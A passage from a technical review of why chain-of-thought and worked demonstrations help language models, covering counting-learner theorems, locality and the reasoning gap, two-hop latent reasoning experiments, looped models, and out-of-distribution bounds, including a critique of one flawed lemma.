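The theorems also require that following the most likely transition at each step leads to the most likely answer. The earlier greedy decoding example, with answers *a* and *b*, does not meet this condition. In such a task, more worked demonstrations would only make the counting learner more likely to give the wrong answer.

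### Tests on language models

Wang, Dong and Lei tested these predictions by changing the demonstrations in the prompt, without any training. For the mathematical tasks they used DeepSeek-Math-7B Base, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

The main task had two steps, each with a random rule such as "add 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise subtract 2". The prompts contained between 8 and 60 demonstrations. Worked demonstrations helped whether the two steps followed the same rule or different ones, but the gain was consistently larger with the same rule. With different rules, the steps gave no advantage at some prompt lengths. The relative advantage of steps grew when the researchers made the rules noisier by moving the probabilities towards one half.

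The effect of noise is what the margins predict. Applying the example rule twice adds 2 with probability 0.64, subtracts 1 with probability 0.32 and subtracts 4 with probability 0.04. The margin is 0.6 for one step and 0.32 for both, so direct answering needs 3.5 times as many observations. If the probability of adding 1 drops to 0.7, the margins become 0.4 and 0.07, and the ratio rises to 33. (Below two thirds, subtracting 1 becomes the likeliest overall result, and the theorem no longer applies.)

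The comparison between same and different rules is harder to interpret. Under the same rule, "add 1, subtract 2" and "subtract 2, add 1" end in the same place, which makes the runner-up more probable. With two rules whose results don't coincide, the runner-up would have a probability of 0.16, and the start-to-end margin would be 0.48 instead of 0.32. Direct answering would then need less than half as many observations. So some of the extra gain under the same rule may come from direct answering being harder, rather than from pooling the steps.

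Two more realistic tasks gave similar results. In modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, worked demonstrations helped more when every step added the same number than when the steps added different numbers. But each question states which numbers to add, so a model that can already do modular addition has no transition rule to learn from the demonstrations.

The other task asked for "the X-th largest city in the Y-th largest state" of the United States. Llama-3-8b-instruct received a prompt containing the rankings by population and by area, followed by 2 to 10 demonstrations. Intermediate steps improved accuracy throughout, and more so when both rankings used the same criterion. This fits the broader idea that steps help more when they reuse a skill, but it doesn't directly test the theorem, because looking up a state and looking up a city within it are different transitions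 even if both rankings are by population.

### Learning each step separately

A learner that does more than count has less trouble with different rules. In *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to infer small neural networks from demonstrations, in a setup much like the first experiment of Hu and colleagues. Each demonstration gave the network's input and output, with or without the values of its hidden units.

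A network with d = 10 inputs, k = 8 hidden units and one output has 10 × 8 weights in the first layer and 8 in the second, 88 in total. An answer-only demonstration provides one equation involving all 88 weights. A worked demonstration also provides the value of every hidden unit. Each unit has only 10 unknown weights, so 10 demonstrations can be enough to find them, and the same 10 work for all eight units. The second layer needs 8. In general, worked demonstrations reduce the number needed from at least the order of k × d to the order of the larger of k and d, even though the two layers have unrelated weights.

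Li and colleagues prove that a transformer could use the intermediate steps in its demonstrations to learn a multilayer network one layer at a time. For each layer, attention first picks out that layer's inputs and outputs from all the demonstrations and sets everything else to zero, a step they call filtering. The model then fits the layer's weights to these pairs by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. The proof assumes that the transformer has a component that can do this fitting, which earlier work had shown to be possible, and that no hidden unit discards information about its inputs. It establishes that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them.

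The experiments used versions of GPT-2 trained from scratch, with up to 100 demonstrations. They compared three formats, which helps show whether the gain comes from steps in the demonstrations or from steps the model writes. The experiments of Hu and colleagues left this question open.

| Format | Small GPT-2 (6 layers) | Standard GPT-2 (12 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | failed | failed |
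| Steps in the demonstrations, direct answer | failed | succeeded |
| Steps in the demonstrations and the output | succeeded with about 60 demonstrations | succeeded |

These results are for 10 inputs and 8 hidden units. The larger model could use the steps in the demonstrations without writing its own, so the information in them was useful by itself. The smaller model succeeded only when it also wrote the intermediate values, which suggests that it could not do all the computation at once. The results don't fully separate the benefit of seeing steps from the benefit of writing them, because the models that wrote steps had also been trained to predict them.

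The number of demonstrations needed changed with the task largely as the theory predicts. With intermediate steps in both places, the small model needed about 60 demonstrations whether the network had 4, 8 or 16 hidden units, and doubling the number of inputs roughly doubled that number. With 64 hidden units, 100 demonstrations were not enough, and the model fell short on the second layer, where the number of unknown weights had grown. The figure of 60 is well above the theoretical 10, partly because about half of the hidden units' values were zero, and a zero shows only that the weighted sum was not positive.

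Two tests by Li and colleagues support the idea of filtering. When they replaced the final answers in the demonstrations with zeros or random numbers, the model predicted the hidden units of a new input just as well. In a longer task with six layers, they replaced all values irrelevant to one layer with random ones, and the error again stayed the same.

The six-layer task also shows that intermediate steps can reduce the number of demonstrations needed even when answer-only demonstrations already contain enough information. Each layer multiplied five numbers by one of four matrices, which stayed the same throughout training and testing, so there were 4⁶, or 4,096, possible combinations. A model that saw all the steps had to remember only the four matrices, and it identified the whole series from a single demonstration. The answer-only model performed like ordinary linear regression, which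 needs five demonstrations here. An ideal reasoner that knew all 4,096 combinations could usually tell them apart from one input and its output, but training had not taught the answer-only model to do this.

### Missing and incorrect steps

Both theories assume that the demonstrations show all the right intermediate values, correctly calculated. Written solutions to word problems often skip steps, and two people may divide the same solution into different steps.

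Skipping a step does limited harm if the model can learn the combined step. In the six-layer task, Li and colleagues also tested demonstrations that showed only every second or third value. The models still needed just one demonstration, but they had to remember 16 or 64 combined matrices instead of four, and training took longer. For the counting learner, skipping a step replaces two transitions with their product. The product may have a smaller margin, and it no longer matches the other steps, which makes pooling harder.

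Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference*, drop the assumption of correct steps. They analyse a one-layer transformer trained on worked examples, and find that the number of demonstrations it needs in a new prompt grows as

1 / (α τ ρ)²

where α is the share of demonstrations that resemble the question, τ measures the share that are accurate, and ρ is higher when the individual steps are more reliable. Halving any one of these quadruples the requirement. Direct answering needs a further condition, that correct pairs of questions and answers dominate the prompt. Even in this analysis, the correct step has to stand out from the errors. If all the demonstrations make the same mistake, adding more of them does not help.

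### Do language models count?

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), small transformers trained on Markov chains learned to count transitions. They first predicted each state from its overall frequency, then switched to counting which states had followed the current one, and came close to the Bayesian optimum. An *induction head*, a part of the network that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieves what followed, can do this counting.

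Pretrained language models are harder to describe. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 open language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions generally approached the optimum as the sequences grew longer, but no single algorithm tested, including several based on the last few observations, matched those predictions in every setting.

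*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports two departures from pure counting, which would start with no preference and weight every toss equally. All the models tested favoured heads before seeing any tosses, and older tosses influenced the predictions less than recent ones. Discounting older observations limits how much a longer prompt can help. If each new observation reduced the weight of earlier ones by 10%, even an endless sequence would be only as informative as about 19 equally weighted observations. With a margin of 0.2, the learner would still pick the wrong outcome about a fifth of the time.

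Errors in the probabilities themselves may do less harm, because the theorems of Wang, Dong and Lei concern only which outcome has the highest predicted probability. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tosses of a biased coin. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to one half, and larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Overestimating the probability of the likelier outcome does not change which outcome is predicted to be likelier.

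The stronger objection is that a counter cannot generalise. A counter that treats telephone codes as unrelated labels cannot use the demonstration that France has code 33 and answer 66 to work out the answer for Japan, whose code is 81. It would have to see 81 paired with 162 first. ChatGPT answered 162 after two demonstrations, presumably because it recognised doubling, a rule it already knew. Wei and colleagues' eight demonstrations could not have taught a counter the arithmetic in GSM8K either. Counting may describe how a model learns an unfamiliar random rule from its prompt, but it poorly describes how worked examples help with familiar arithmetic.

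Seeing intermediate steps can greatly reduce the number of examples needed or barely reduce it, even when the same rule produces every step. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, compare full chains with answers alone as examples for training a model rather than prompting it. They assume that one deterministic rule produces every token from all the text before it, and that the set of possible rules is not too rich to learn. With full chains, the number of training examples needed does not grow with the length of the chain. With answers alone, it can stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the set of rules.

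For random steps, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves the weaker guarantee that learning from full chains of M steps to accuracy ε takes no more examples than learning a single step to accuracy ε/M. Because the errors of individual steps add up, a chain of ten steps may require each step to be ten times as accurate as the whole chain.

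## Linking facts that never appear together in training

Training text often contains the separate links in a chain of reasoning, but not the whole chain or the question paired with its final answer. Encyclopedia pages about countries usually name the capital, and pages about cities usually describe the climate, but pages about France seldom mention the climate of Paris. A model trained on such pages may learn both links well and still have little basis for directly answering a question about the climate of France's capital. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can answer from what it learned about Paris.

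Prystawski and colleagues use this example to explain why a model might learn a direct link badly. They propose that training text is *local*, meaning that each document covers a small group of closely related things, and that the groups overlap. A appears with B, and B with C, but A never appears with C. The *reasoning gap* is how much more accurate estimates are when made through intermediate variables such as B than when made directly.

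### A theorem about chains

Their theorem covers a row of variables Y₁, Y₂, …, Y_N. Each takes one of k values and depends only on the variable before it. Every training example shows two neighbours, such as Y₃ and Y₄, so variables further apart never appear together.

The usual training loss puts no constraint on predictions about pairs that never occur, so the theorem needs some assumption about them. Prystawski and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

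R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

H is the cross-entropy, the average of −log q over sequences drawn from the first distribution. The training data have distribution p, and u is uniform over all possible sequences, including those that pair distant variables. The second term therefore pushes every prediction towards the uniform distribution.

The distribution that minimises a sum of two cross-entropies is a weighted average of the two targets. For neighbours, this gives

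q(Y_{i+1} | Y_i) = w p(Y_{i+1} | Y_i) + (1 − w)/k

where w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for pairs that are more common in training. For variables that never appear together, only the second term of the loss applies, and the prediction is the guess 1/k.

Now let the model fill in the variables between question and answer one at a time. Each link keeps a share w of the truth and replaces the rest with a guess. Summing over the middle variable of a two-link chain gives

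Σ q(Y₂ | Y₁) q(Y₃ | Y₂) = w² p(Y₃ | Y₁) + (1 − w²)/k

With m links, the chained estimate keeps a share W = w^m of the truth, or the product of the separate weights if they differ. The two biases are then

direct: | p − 1/k |

chained: (1 − W) | p − 1/k |

The chained estimate is less biased than the direct one, unless the true probability equals the uniform guess, in which case both biases are zero. Suppose each variable has two values and copies its neighbour with probability 0.9, and w = 0.5. The true probability that Y₃ equals Y₁ is 0.82. The direct estimate is 0.50 and the chained estimate is 0.58, which is better but still poor. The advantage shrinks with every further link because W shrinks.

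The proof also requires that, for each value of a variable, the probabilities of reaching it from the k values of its neighbour add up to 1. The theorem's main statement omits this condition. Without it, a uniform guess about one variable does not lead to a uniform guess about the next, and chaining can do worse than guessing directly. In the earlier three-variable example, C=1 has probability 0.8 after B=1 and 0.1 after B=0. If a question makes B=1 with probability 0.6, the true probability of C=1 is 0.52. With w = 0.5, the direct guess is off by 0.02 and the chained estimate by almost 0.03.

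Prystawski and colleagues note that the condition is unnecessary if the model uses each variable's overall frequency, its base rate, instead of a uniform guess. Averaging the true probabilities of C given B, weighted by the base rates of B, gives the base rates of C, so the formula still works. They found that models do tend towards base rates for unseen pairs, though the theory does not explain why.

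*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) studies a version of this problem without the added loss term. It analyses how training changes a model that sees A → B and B → C in separate examples. The model's probability of giving B after A approaches 1, but it cannot give C directly from A. It may learn to do so if both steps appear in the same training sequence.

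### Networks of 100 variables

To test whether transformers show a reasoning gap in less tidy settings, Prystawski and colleagues generated 100 random networks, each with 100 binary variables and 100 links between them. In each network, they took the 50 pairs of unlinked variables that carried the most information about each other and held out a random 25, so that no training sample contained both members of a held-out pair. They then kept the ten networks whose held-out pairs were most strongly related, because with weak relationships a model could score well by giving the base rate regardless of the question.

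For each network and each kind of training data, they trained a GPT-2-style transformer with about 33 million parameters on a million samples. A sample was a list of variables in random order, with lines such as "X42=1". There were three kinds of training data:

- *Local* samples contained a randomly chosen variable and those within a few links of it, with each variable dropped one time in five.
- *Wrongly local* samples took their groups from a different network, so variables that appeared together often had little influence on each other.
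- *Fully observed* samples contained nearly all the variables, minus one from each held-out pair.

The researchers then used four methods to ask each model for the probability of one variable given another. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, scaffolded generation, it wrote values for the ideal intermediate variables in order before answering. In the third, free generation, it chose its own intermediate variables until it reached the target. In the fourth, a control, it wrote values for the same number of irrelevant variables before answering.

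With local data, scaffolded and free generation had about the same error on held-out pairs, significantly lower than that of direct answering. Irrelevant steps were no better than none, so the gain did not come from writing more text. With fully observed data, free generation had no substantial advantage over direct answering.

The table gives mean squared differences between probabilities. The first column of numbers covers strongly related pairs that appeared together in training. The other two cover held-out pairs and show how far the model's estimates were from the target variable's base rate. The estimates would equal the base rate if the question had no effect on them.

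| Training data | Seen pairs: direct answer against truth | Held-out pairs: direct answer against base rate | Held-out pairs: scaffolded answer against base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, geometric group sizes | 0.004 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Local, Zipfian group sizes | 0.003 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
| Fully observed | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.110 |
| Wrongly local, geometric | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| Wrongly local, Zipfian | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.043 |

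The geometric and Zipfian versions differ only in how group size varies. Models trained on local data answered almost perfectly without intermediate steps when the two variables had appeared together in training. Models trained on data with the wrong local groupings learned few reliable links, so they had little to build a chain from.

The held-out figures fit the theorem less well. A model that fell back entirely on base rates would score zero in the third column, and the wrongly local models came fairly close. But the direct answers of the models trained on local data differed from the base rates by about 0.11 for held-out pairs, as much as their nearly perfect answers for seen pairs did. These distances do not show whether the held-out answers moved in the right direction, and those answers were still less accurate than chained ones. Still, the models had evidently learned something about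 pairs they had never seen, whereas the theorem predicts that they would answer with base rates.

Free generation depends on the model choosing useful steps. Models trained on local data wrote chains that blocked every path of influence between question and answer 70% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained on wrongly local data. Models trained on fully observed data reached 69%, probably because they wrote so many variables that the right ones were usually among them. Free generation matched the ideal scaffold even though its chains left at least one path open 30% of the time, so a complete block was not essential.

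With one or two sampled chains instead of ten, the chained estimate had a larger error than the direct one. Its error was smaller only with more than three chains. The gap also held for architectures with 4 million to 87 million parameters.

Combining local data with intermediate steps reduced the amount of training data needed. With free generation on local data, accuracy levelled off after about 200 million tokens. A model trained on all the variables, including the held-out pairs, needed about 650 million tokens to match that accuracy by answering directly, although it could eventually do better. Part of the difference may arise because a local sample consists of variables that influence each other, while a full sample of 100 variables consists mostly of unrelated pairs.

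*The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) restates the theorem for reasoning steps and offers indirect evidence that real training text is local in this sense. It represents texts as vectors and measures how closely existing training data covers new solutions. Single steps had a cosine similarity of 0.935 to the training data, compared with 0.760 for whole solutions, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. This fits the idea that familiar steps occur in unfamiliar sequences. However, vector similarity is weak evidence of whether the training data contain the direct link from a question to its answer.

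Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that their findings mainly concern zero-shot CoT. The theory could therefore explain why Kojima and colleagues' instruction helped, but not why worked demonstrations helped more.

### What a demonstration adds

*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) adds demonstrations to a similar setting. The variables are letters with whole-number values, and each link adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For example, if B is always A + 1 and C is always B + 2, then A = 100 gives B = 101 and C = 103.

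The training text contained only fragments of the full chain, mixed with unrelated letters that had random values. A training example might read A = 100, Z = 3, B = 101, H = 1, where only A and B belong to the chain. Several examples with the same letters in the same order formed one document, so the model could learn to use earlier examples. In the test, the model saw zero to four worked demonstrations of the full chain, which never occurred in training, and then had to produce the complete chain without the unrelated letters.

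Yin and Wang trained small three-layer transformers on fragments of up to 6 letters, then tested them on the full chains of 5, 10 or 15 letters. They scored separately whether the models wrote the right letters in the right order and whether they gave the right value for a letter when the preceding steps were correct. Without demonstrations, the models almost always got the values right but almost never the order. One worked demonstration sharply raised the accuracy of whole chains, but further demonstrations either didn't improve it or slightly lowered it.

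In the latent-variable theory, the order acts as the task θ, which the demonstration reveals. The new values are the hidden steps z, which the model works out from links it learned in training. The experiment is therefore one of the few that combine the theory's outer and inner sums.

The fragments had to be long enough. Accuracy stayed low when they were less than 0.3 times the length of the full chain, and approached 100% at that ratio, so three-letter fragments could support a ten-letter chain. The model also needed enough attention to find the next letter in the demonstration. For a chain of five letters and fragments of up to three, accuracy on whole chains was as follows:

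| Network | Letters in the right order | Values | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2 layers, 2 attention heads per layer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 1 head | 76.8% | 100% | 76.6% |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 2 heads | 77.6% | 100% | 77.6% |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 1 head | 2.6% | 100% | 2.2% |
| Network without attention, 4 layers | 48.4% | 29.0% | 0.2% |

Yin and Wang attribute this to two mechanisms. Induction heads retrieve the next letter from the demonstration, and other attention heads then pick out the value of the preceding letter in the chain. To test the second mechanism, they changed one earlier value at random and tried to recover it from the model's internal state just before the model wrote the next value. On test chains, they could recover the preceding letter's value 74% to 82% of the time, and other letters' values less than 5% of the time.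 They also prove that a two-layer transformer can carry out the whole procedure, but not that training will find it.

Yin and Wang's design makes demonstrations more necessary than they might be elsewhere. Unrelated letters followed the chain's letters throughout training, so training gave a model no basis for continuing with the next link unless it saw a demonstration. In the networks of Prystawski and colleagues, useful intermediate variables often appeared near the variables they linked in the training text, and the models often produced them without prompting. Yin and Wang's demonstrations also show the entire route from A to C through B, so the model has to follow it with new numbers but does not have to find it.

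The test also does not show that worked demonstrations beat answer-only ones. Every link adds a constant, so the total to add can be calculated from a single pair of first and last values. Comparing more worked demonstrations with fewer therefore cannot separate the benefit of the steps from the benefit of having such pairs.

The overlap between fragments can matter more than their length. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model trained on short reasoning paths can generalise to much longer ones when only the last few tokens determine which tokens may come next. Every link must still occur somewhere in the training data.

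### Facts learned in separate documents

Experiments on large models test the France example more directly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on invented facts about 693 sets of two people and a city. Each set had one fact about whom a character had married and another about where the spouse was born. The two facts never appeared in the same document. The researchers then asked the models where the character's spouse was born. This is called a *two-hop question* because answering it requires two facts in sequence.

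For 450 of the sets, the training data also included two-hop questions, answered both with and without steps, to teach the models how to answer such questions. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 sets. All four models recalled the single facts and did well on two-hop questions when they wrote the spouse's name first. Without steps, their accuracy was at chance. In the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the correct answer was also no more probable than a random answer from the test set.

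Placing the two facts in the same training document raised direct accuracy above zero. Putting them in the prompt without any fine-tuning, among facts about ten other sets of names, did too. So far the results agree with the locality theory, because direct answers fail when the first and last items have never appeared together and improve when they have.

A further experiment, by Balesni and colleagues, does not fit this pattern. They taught Llama 3 8B new facts linking fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asked, for example, who created that language. The fictional person could not have appeared with the answer in training, but the model still answered about 20% of these questions correctly without intermediate steps. It knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the existing ones, so it would have scored about 65% if it had always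 combined them correctly. Separating the facts in training made direct answers much less accurate, but still better than guessing.

### Where the second lookup fails

The contrast suggests that how a model stores a fact matters, as well as which facts occur together. In a two-hop question, the result of the first lookup has to serve as the input to the second. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a representation suited to outputting a name may be unsuitable as an input. The problem disappears when the model writes the name, because it then reads the name back as ordinary text.

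In their experiments, neither of two attempted fixes raised accuracy on the invented facts above chance when the model answered directly. One forced the model to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, since information passes through the layers in order. The other trained the model's internal state to indicate the intermediate person.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbolic facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in the two-hop training questions, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

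Their analysis suggests that, for a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A two-hop question requires a second lookup in the upper layers, which have not learned to look up facts that appeared only on their own in training. Zhang and colleagues made the model run its input through the same four layers twice, so that both lookups used the same parameters. This *looped* model generalised to all the kinds of two-hop question that the original model had failed.

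*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports a related fault in fine-tuning pretrained models. Shi taught models counterfactual facts, such as a person's new country of citizenship, then asked two-hop questions that combined these with facts the models already knew, such as that country's head of state. The models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions without intermediate steps. In 25% to 56% of the errors, they gave the intermediate item, such as the country instead of its head of state.

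The model's internal state for the phrase describing the person's country still resembled the state for the old country more often than the state for the new one. When Shi replaced it with the state the original model produced for the new country's name, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 21–28% to about 55% on Qwen2.5-7B. Shi then added a term to the training loss that makes the two states match, which requires no two-hop training questions.

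| Model | Original facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with matched states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

The figures are accuracies on 213 two-hop questions answered without intermediate steps. The first column shows the unmodified model's accuracy on the same kinds of question about its original facts.

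Together with the looped-model result, this finding limits how much locality alone can explain. Both interventions helped models answer questions whose first and last items had never appeared together, without adding any text that joined them. Without such text, the model has no direct evidence linking the items, but it need not guess if its layers can pass the intermediate item from one lookup to the next. Writing the item down is a dependable way to pass it on, and a model that can do so internally gains less from writing.

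### Current models without written steps

Outside controlled experiments, a model that answers correctly without written steps may have remembered the answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* Without written steps, the best models combined the facts on 80% of questions where the intermediate answer was a country, but on only 5% where it was a year. Accuracy was much higher with written steps. The locality theory does not obviously explain the difference between countries and years, since both types of question were screened.

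In more recent tests, too, knowing each fact is not enough to answer multi-step questions reliably. *Omanic* (2026) grouped such questions by how many of their component questions a model answered wrongly. Where the model got every component question right, its accuracy when answering the full question directly was still only about 60%.

Models can struggle to link facts even when all of them are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, transformers were right about half the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the in-prompt successes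 of Balesni and colleagues, unless differences in training between the two studies explain it.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to answer questions with two, three or four hops without writing out intermediate steps. The models could learn this, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

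The largest recent improvement comes from an informal study. In September 2026, Subramani wrote 24 multi-hop prompts and put each to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times, with an instruction to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. One family of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one after whom a city's airport is named. Subramani varied how indirectly the question identified the city:

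| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube given as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm given as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. Many of the questions were new, so the models probably hadn't memorized the answers, although Astra may have skipped some of the intended hops. Astra's accuracy still fell from 100% to 20% as the description became less direct, so it still needs intermediate steps on longer chains, even though it can combine some facts silently.

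Subramani suggests that Astra does better because it reportedly uses a looped architecture, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts from the same layers. That would be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results on a small looped model. But Raschka, discussing these reports, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token, which a larger model can also do. Astra and Sol differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the cause.

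## New combinations of steps and unfamiliar questions

Hu and colleagues assume in their error bound that pretraining included the user's task and that the new question resembles those in the demonstrations. Real prompts often break one or both assumptions. A user may combine familiar steps in a way that no training document did, or ask about a case that would rarely appear among such demonstrations.

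### What Bayesian averaging promises

Hu and colleagues divide the prompting error into two parts. The *in-context error* comes from uncertainty about the task that remains after the demonstrations. The *query error* comes from a mismatch between the new question and those in the demonstrations. The bounds described so far set the query error to zero.

Bayes' rule shows what such a mismatch does. Once the model has read the demonstrations and the question x, the odds of a wrong task θ against the true one are

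[ p(θ) / p(θ*) ] × Π_i [ p(s_i | θ) / p(s_i | θ*) ] × [ p(x | θ) / p(x | θ*) ]

The last factor appears because the question is evidence about the task. In the telephone example, the probabilities after the demonstration "United States, 2" were 0.8 for doubling the code and 0.2 for adding one. Suppose that one in 10,000 questions is about Japan in documents about doubling, compared with one in ten in documents about adding one. A question about Japan then multiplies the odds of adding one by 1,000, from 0.25 to 250, and an ideal model outputs 82 instead of 162.

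The question counts only once, however, while each demonstration adds evidence. If the last factor is at most 1,000 for every wrong task, it multiplies the bound in Theorem 7 by at most √1000, or about 32. With λ = 0.5, seven more demonstrations make up for that. If the true task never produces the question, the factor has no upper limit. *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (Wang, Chang and Wu, 2025) points out that Hu and colleagues' bound for out-of-distribution prompts assumes that the training and test distributions cover the same possibilities.

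A task that had no probability in pretraining is a worse problem. Its prior is zero, and Bayes' rule keeps its posterior at zero whatever the demonstrations show. In Theorem 7, the factor 1/√p(θ*) becomes infinite. (Hu and colleagues need only some task with the same answers to have had positive probability, but a new task may have no such substitute.)

Suppose pretraining covered only doubling and adding one, and 1% of the answers were random slips. A user then demonstrates tripling, with 3 for the United States and 99 for France. Under either trained rule, these answers must be slips, and they are equally improbable, so the posterior stays at 0.8 for doubling and 0.2 for adding one. An ideal model still gives 162, the doubled answer, a probability of about 0.79 for Japan, however many examples of tripling the user adds. Without the slips, no trained task could have produced the prompt.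 The posterior would then be undefined, because Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero, and the training loss would not constrain the model's answer.

A real model would probably notice the tripling, because its training text contains that rule too. A new combination of familiar steps is harder. If a task has three steps with four options each, there are 64 combinations. A model that learned exactly which combinations occurred in training would give all the others a probability of zero. A model that learned separate priors for the three steps would give each combination a probability of 1/64, including those it had never seen. Only the second model could infer a new combination from demonstrations, and the theory doesn't explain why training would produce that model.

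### Recombined and rescaled steps

Wang, Chang and Wu tested a case with these numbers. Each task has three hidden offsets, one for the question and one for each of two steps, and each offset is −2, −1, 1 or 2. The question is a random number plus the first offset. Each step adds the next offset to the previous value. Any negative result, including the question, is halved. For example, with offsets of −2, 1 and 2, a random number of 0.048 gives the question −0.976, the step 0.024 and the answer 2.024.

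They trained a version of GPT-2, adapted to read and write numbers, on some of the 64 combinations and tested it on the rest. Each training sequence contained 20 examples of one task. Every offset in the test had occurred at the same position in training, so only the combinations were new.

The error on new combinations fell as training included more of the 64, even beyond the four that are enough to show all four offsets in all three positions. The error was higher for the final answer than for the step before it, which suggests that errors accumulate along the chain.

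This task suits recombination well because a worked demonstration shows the value before and after each step. A model can therefore infer each offset separately, without knowing which offsets usually go together.

In a second test, the researchers multiplied all the offsets by a constant between 0.5 and 1.5. The error grew as the constant moved away from 1, and it grew more when the offsets increased, since larger offsets produce more values outside the training range. A third test asked for the mean of four numbers and then its square. The fractional parts were below 0.5 in training and at least 0.5 in the test, and the error rose with the size of the test numbers.

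### A bound based on smoothness

Measures such as the KL divergence become infinite or undefined when training and test inputs do not overlap. Wang, Chang and Wu instead use the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every training input is 0 and every test input is 0.1, the KL divergence is infinite but the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.1.

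Let F be the model's prediction, G the correct answer, ε the mean squared error on the training distribution and d the Wasserstein distance to the test distribution. Their bound is

test error ≤ 6A² exp( −C d^(−1/(s+1)) log(1/d) ) + 3ε + 3L²d²

where L limits how fast the correct answer changes with the input, and A and C depend on the model. The model must belong to a *Gevrey class*, a family of very smooth functions. For a function of one variable, this means that the k-th derivative is at most a constant times R^k (k!)^s for some R and s. Lower values of s mean smoother functions. Transformers with smooth components meet the condition.

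The bound can't be right as stated. Suppose the model is F(x) = 10x and the correct answer is G(x) = x. If every training input is 0, the training error is zero. If every test input is d, the squared error is 81d². For small d, this is larger than the bound, which is 3d² plus a term that shrinks faster than any power of d.

The mistake is in a lemma which implies that a smooth model's output barely changes at all when its input changes slightly. The proof expands the model in a Taylor series but keeps only the remainder, dropping the linear and other lower-order terms, so the lemma holds only for constant functions.

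A simpler bound does hold. If the model's output changes at most L_F times as fast as its input, and no two inputs are further apart than D, then

test error ≤ 3ε + 3(L_F² + L²) D d

This confirms that a small shift does limited harm to a model whose output changes slowly. But like the original, it applies to any such predictor and does not depend on reasoning steps.

Wang, Chang and Wu plotted their bound next to the measured errors and found similar shapes. This is a weak test, because they chose the constants to bring out the shape of the bound. Their distance estimate for recombined steps fails when training covers nearly every combination. With 63 combinations in training and one held out, their formula gives a distance of at most 0.49, but with the same random numbers, 20 worked examples of any two different combinations are at least 2.2 apart. The distance does not approach zero as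 training covers more combinations, so it does not explain why the error fell.

### How sharply the loss changes

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, also start from the distance between a new prompt and the training prompts, but they add a measure of how clearly the demonstrations identify the task. Let ℓ(z) be the difference between the model's output for prompt z and the output of an ideal model. They draw a straight line from the new prompt to a training prompt, in the space of vectors that represent text inside the model. Their bound, in its informal version, is

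ℓ(z) ≤ constant × κ^(L²) × (largest loss on any training prompt)

Here L is the steepest rate at which the loss changes along the line, multiplied by the line's length. The number κ is greater than 1 and increases as less of the line lies in the region covered by training.

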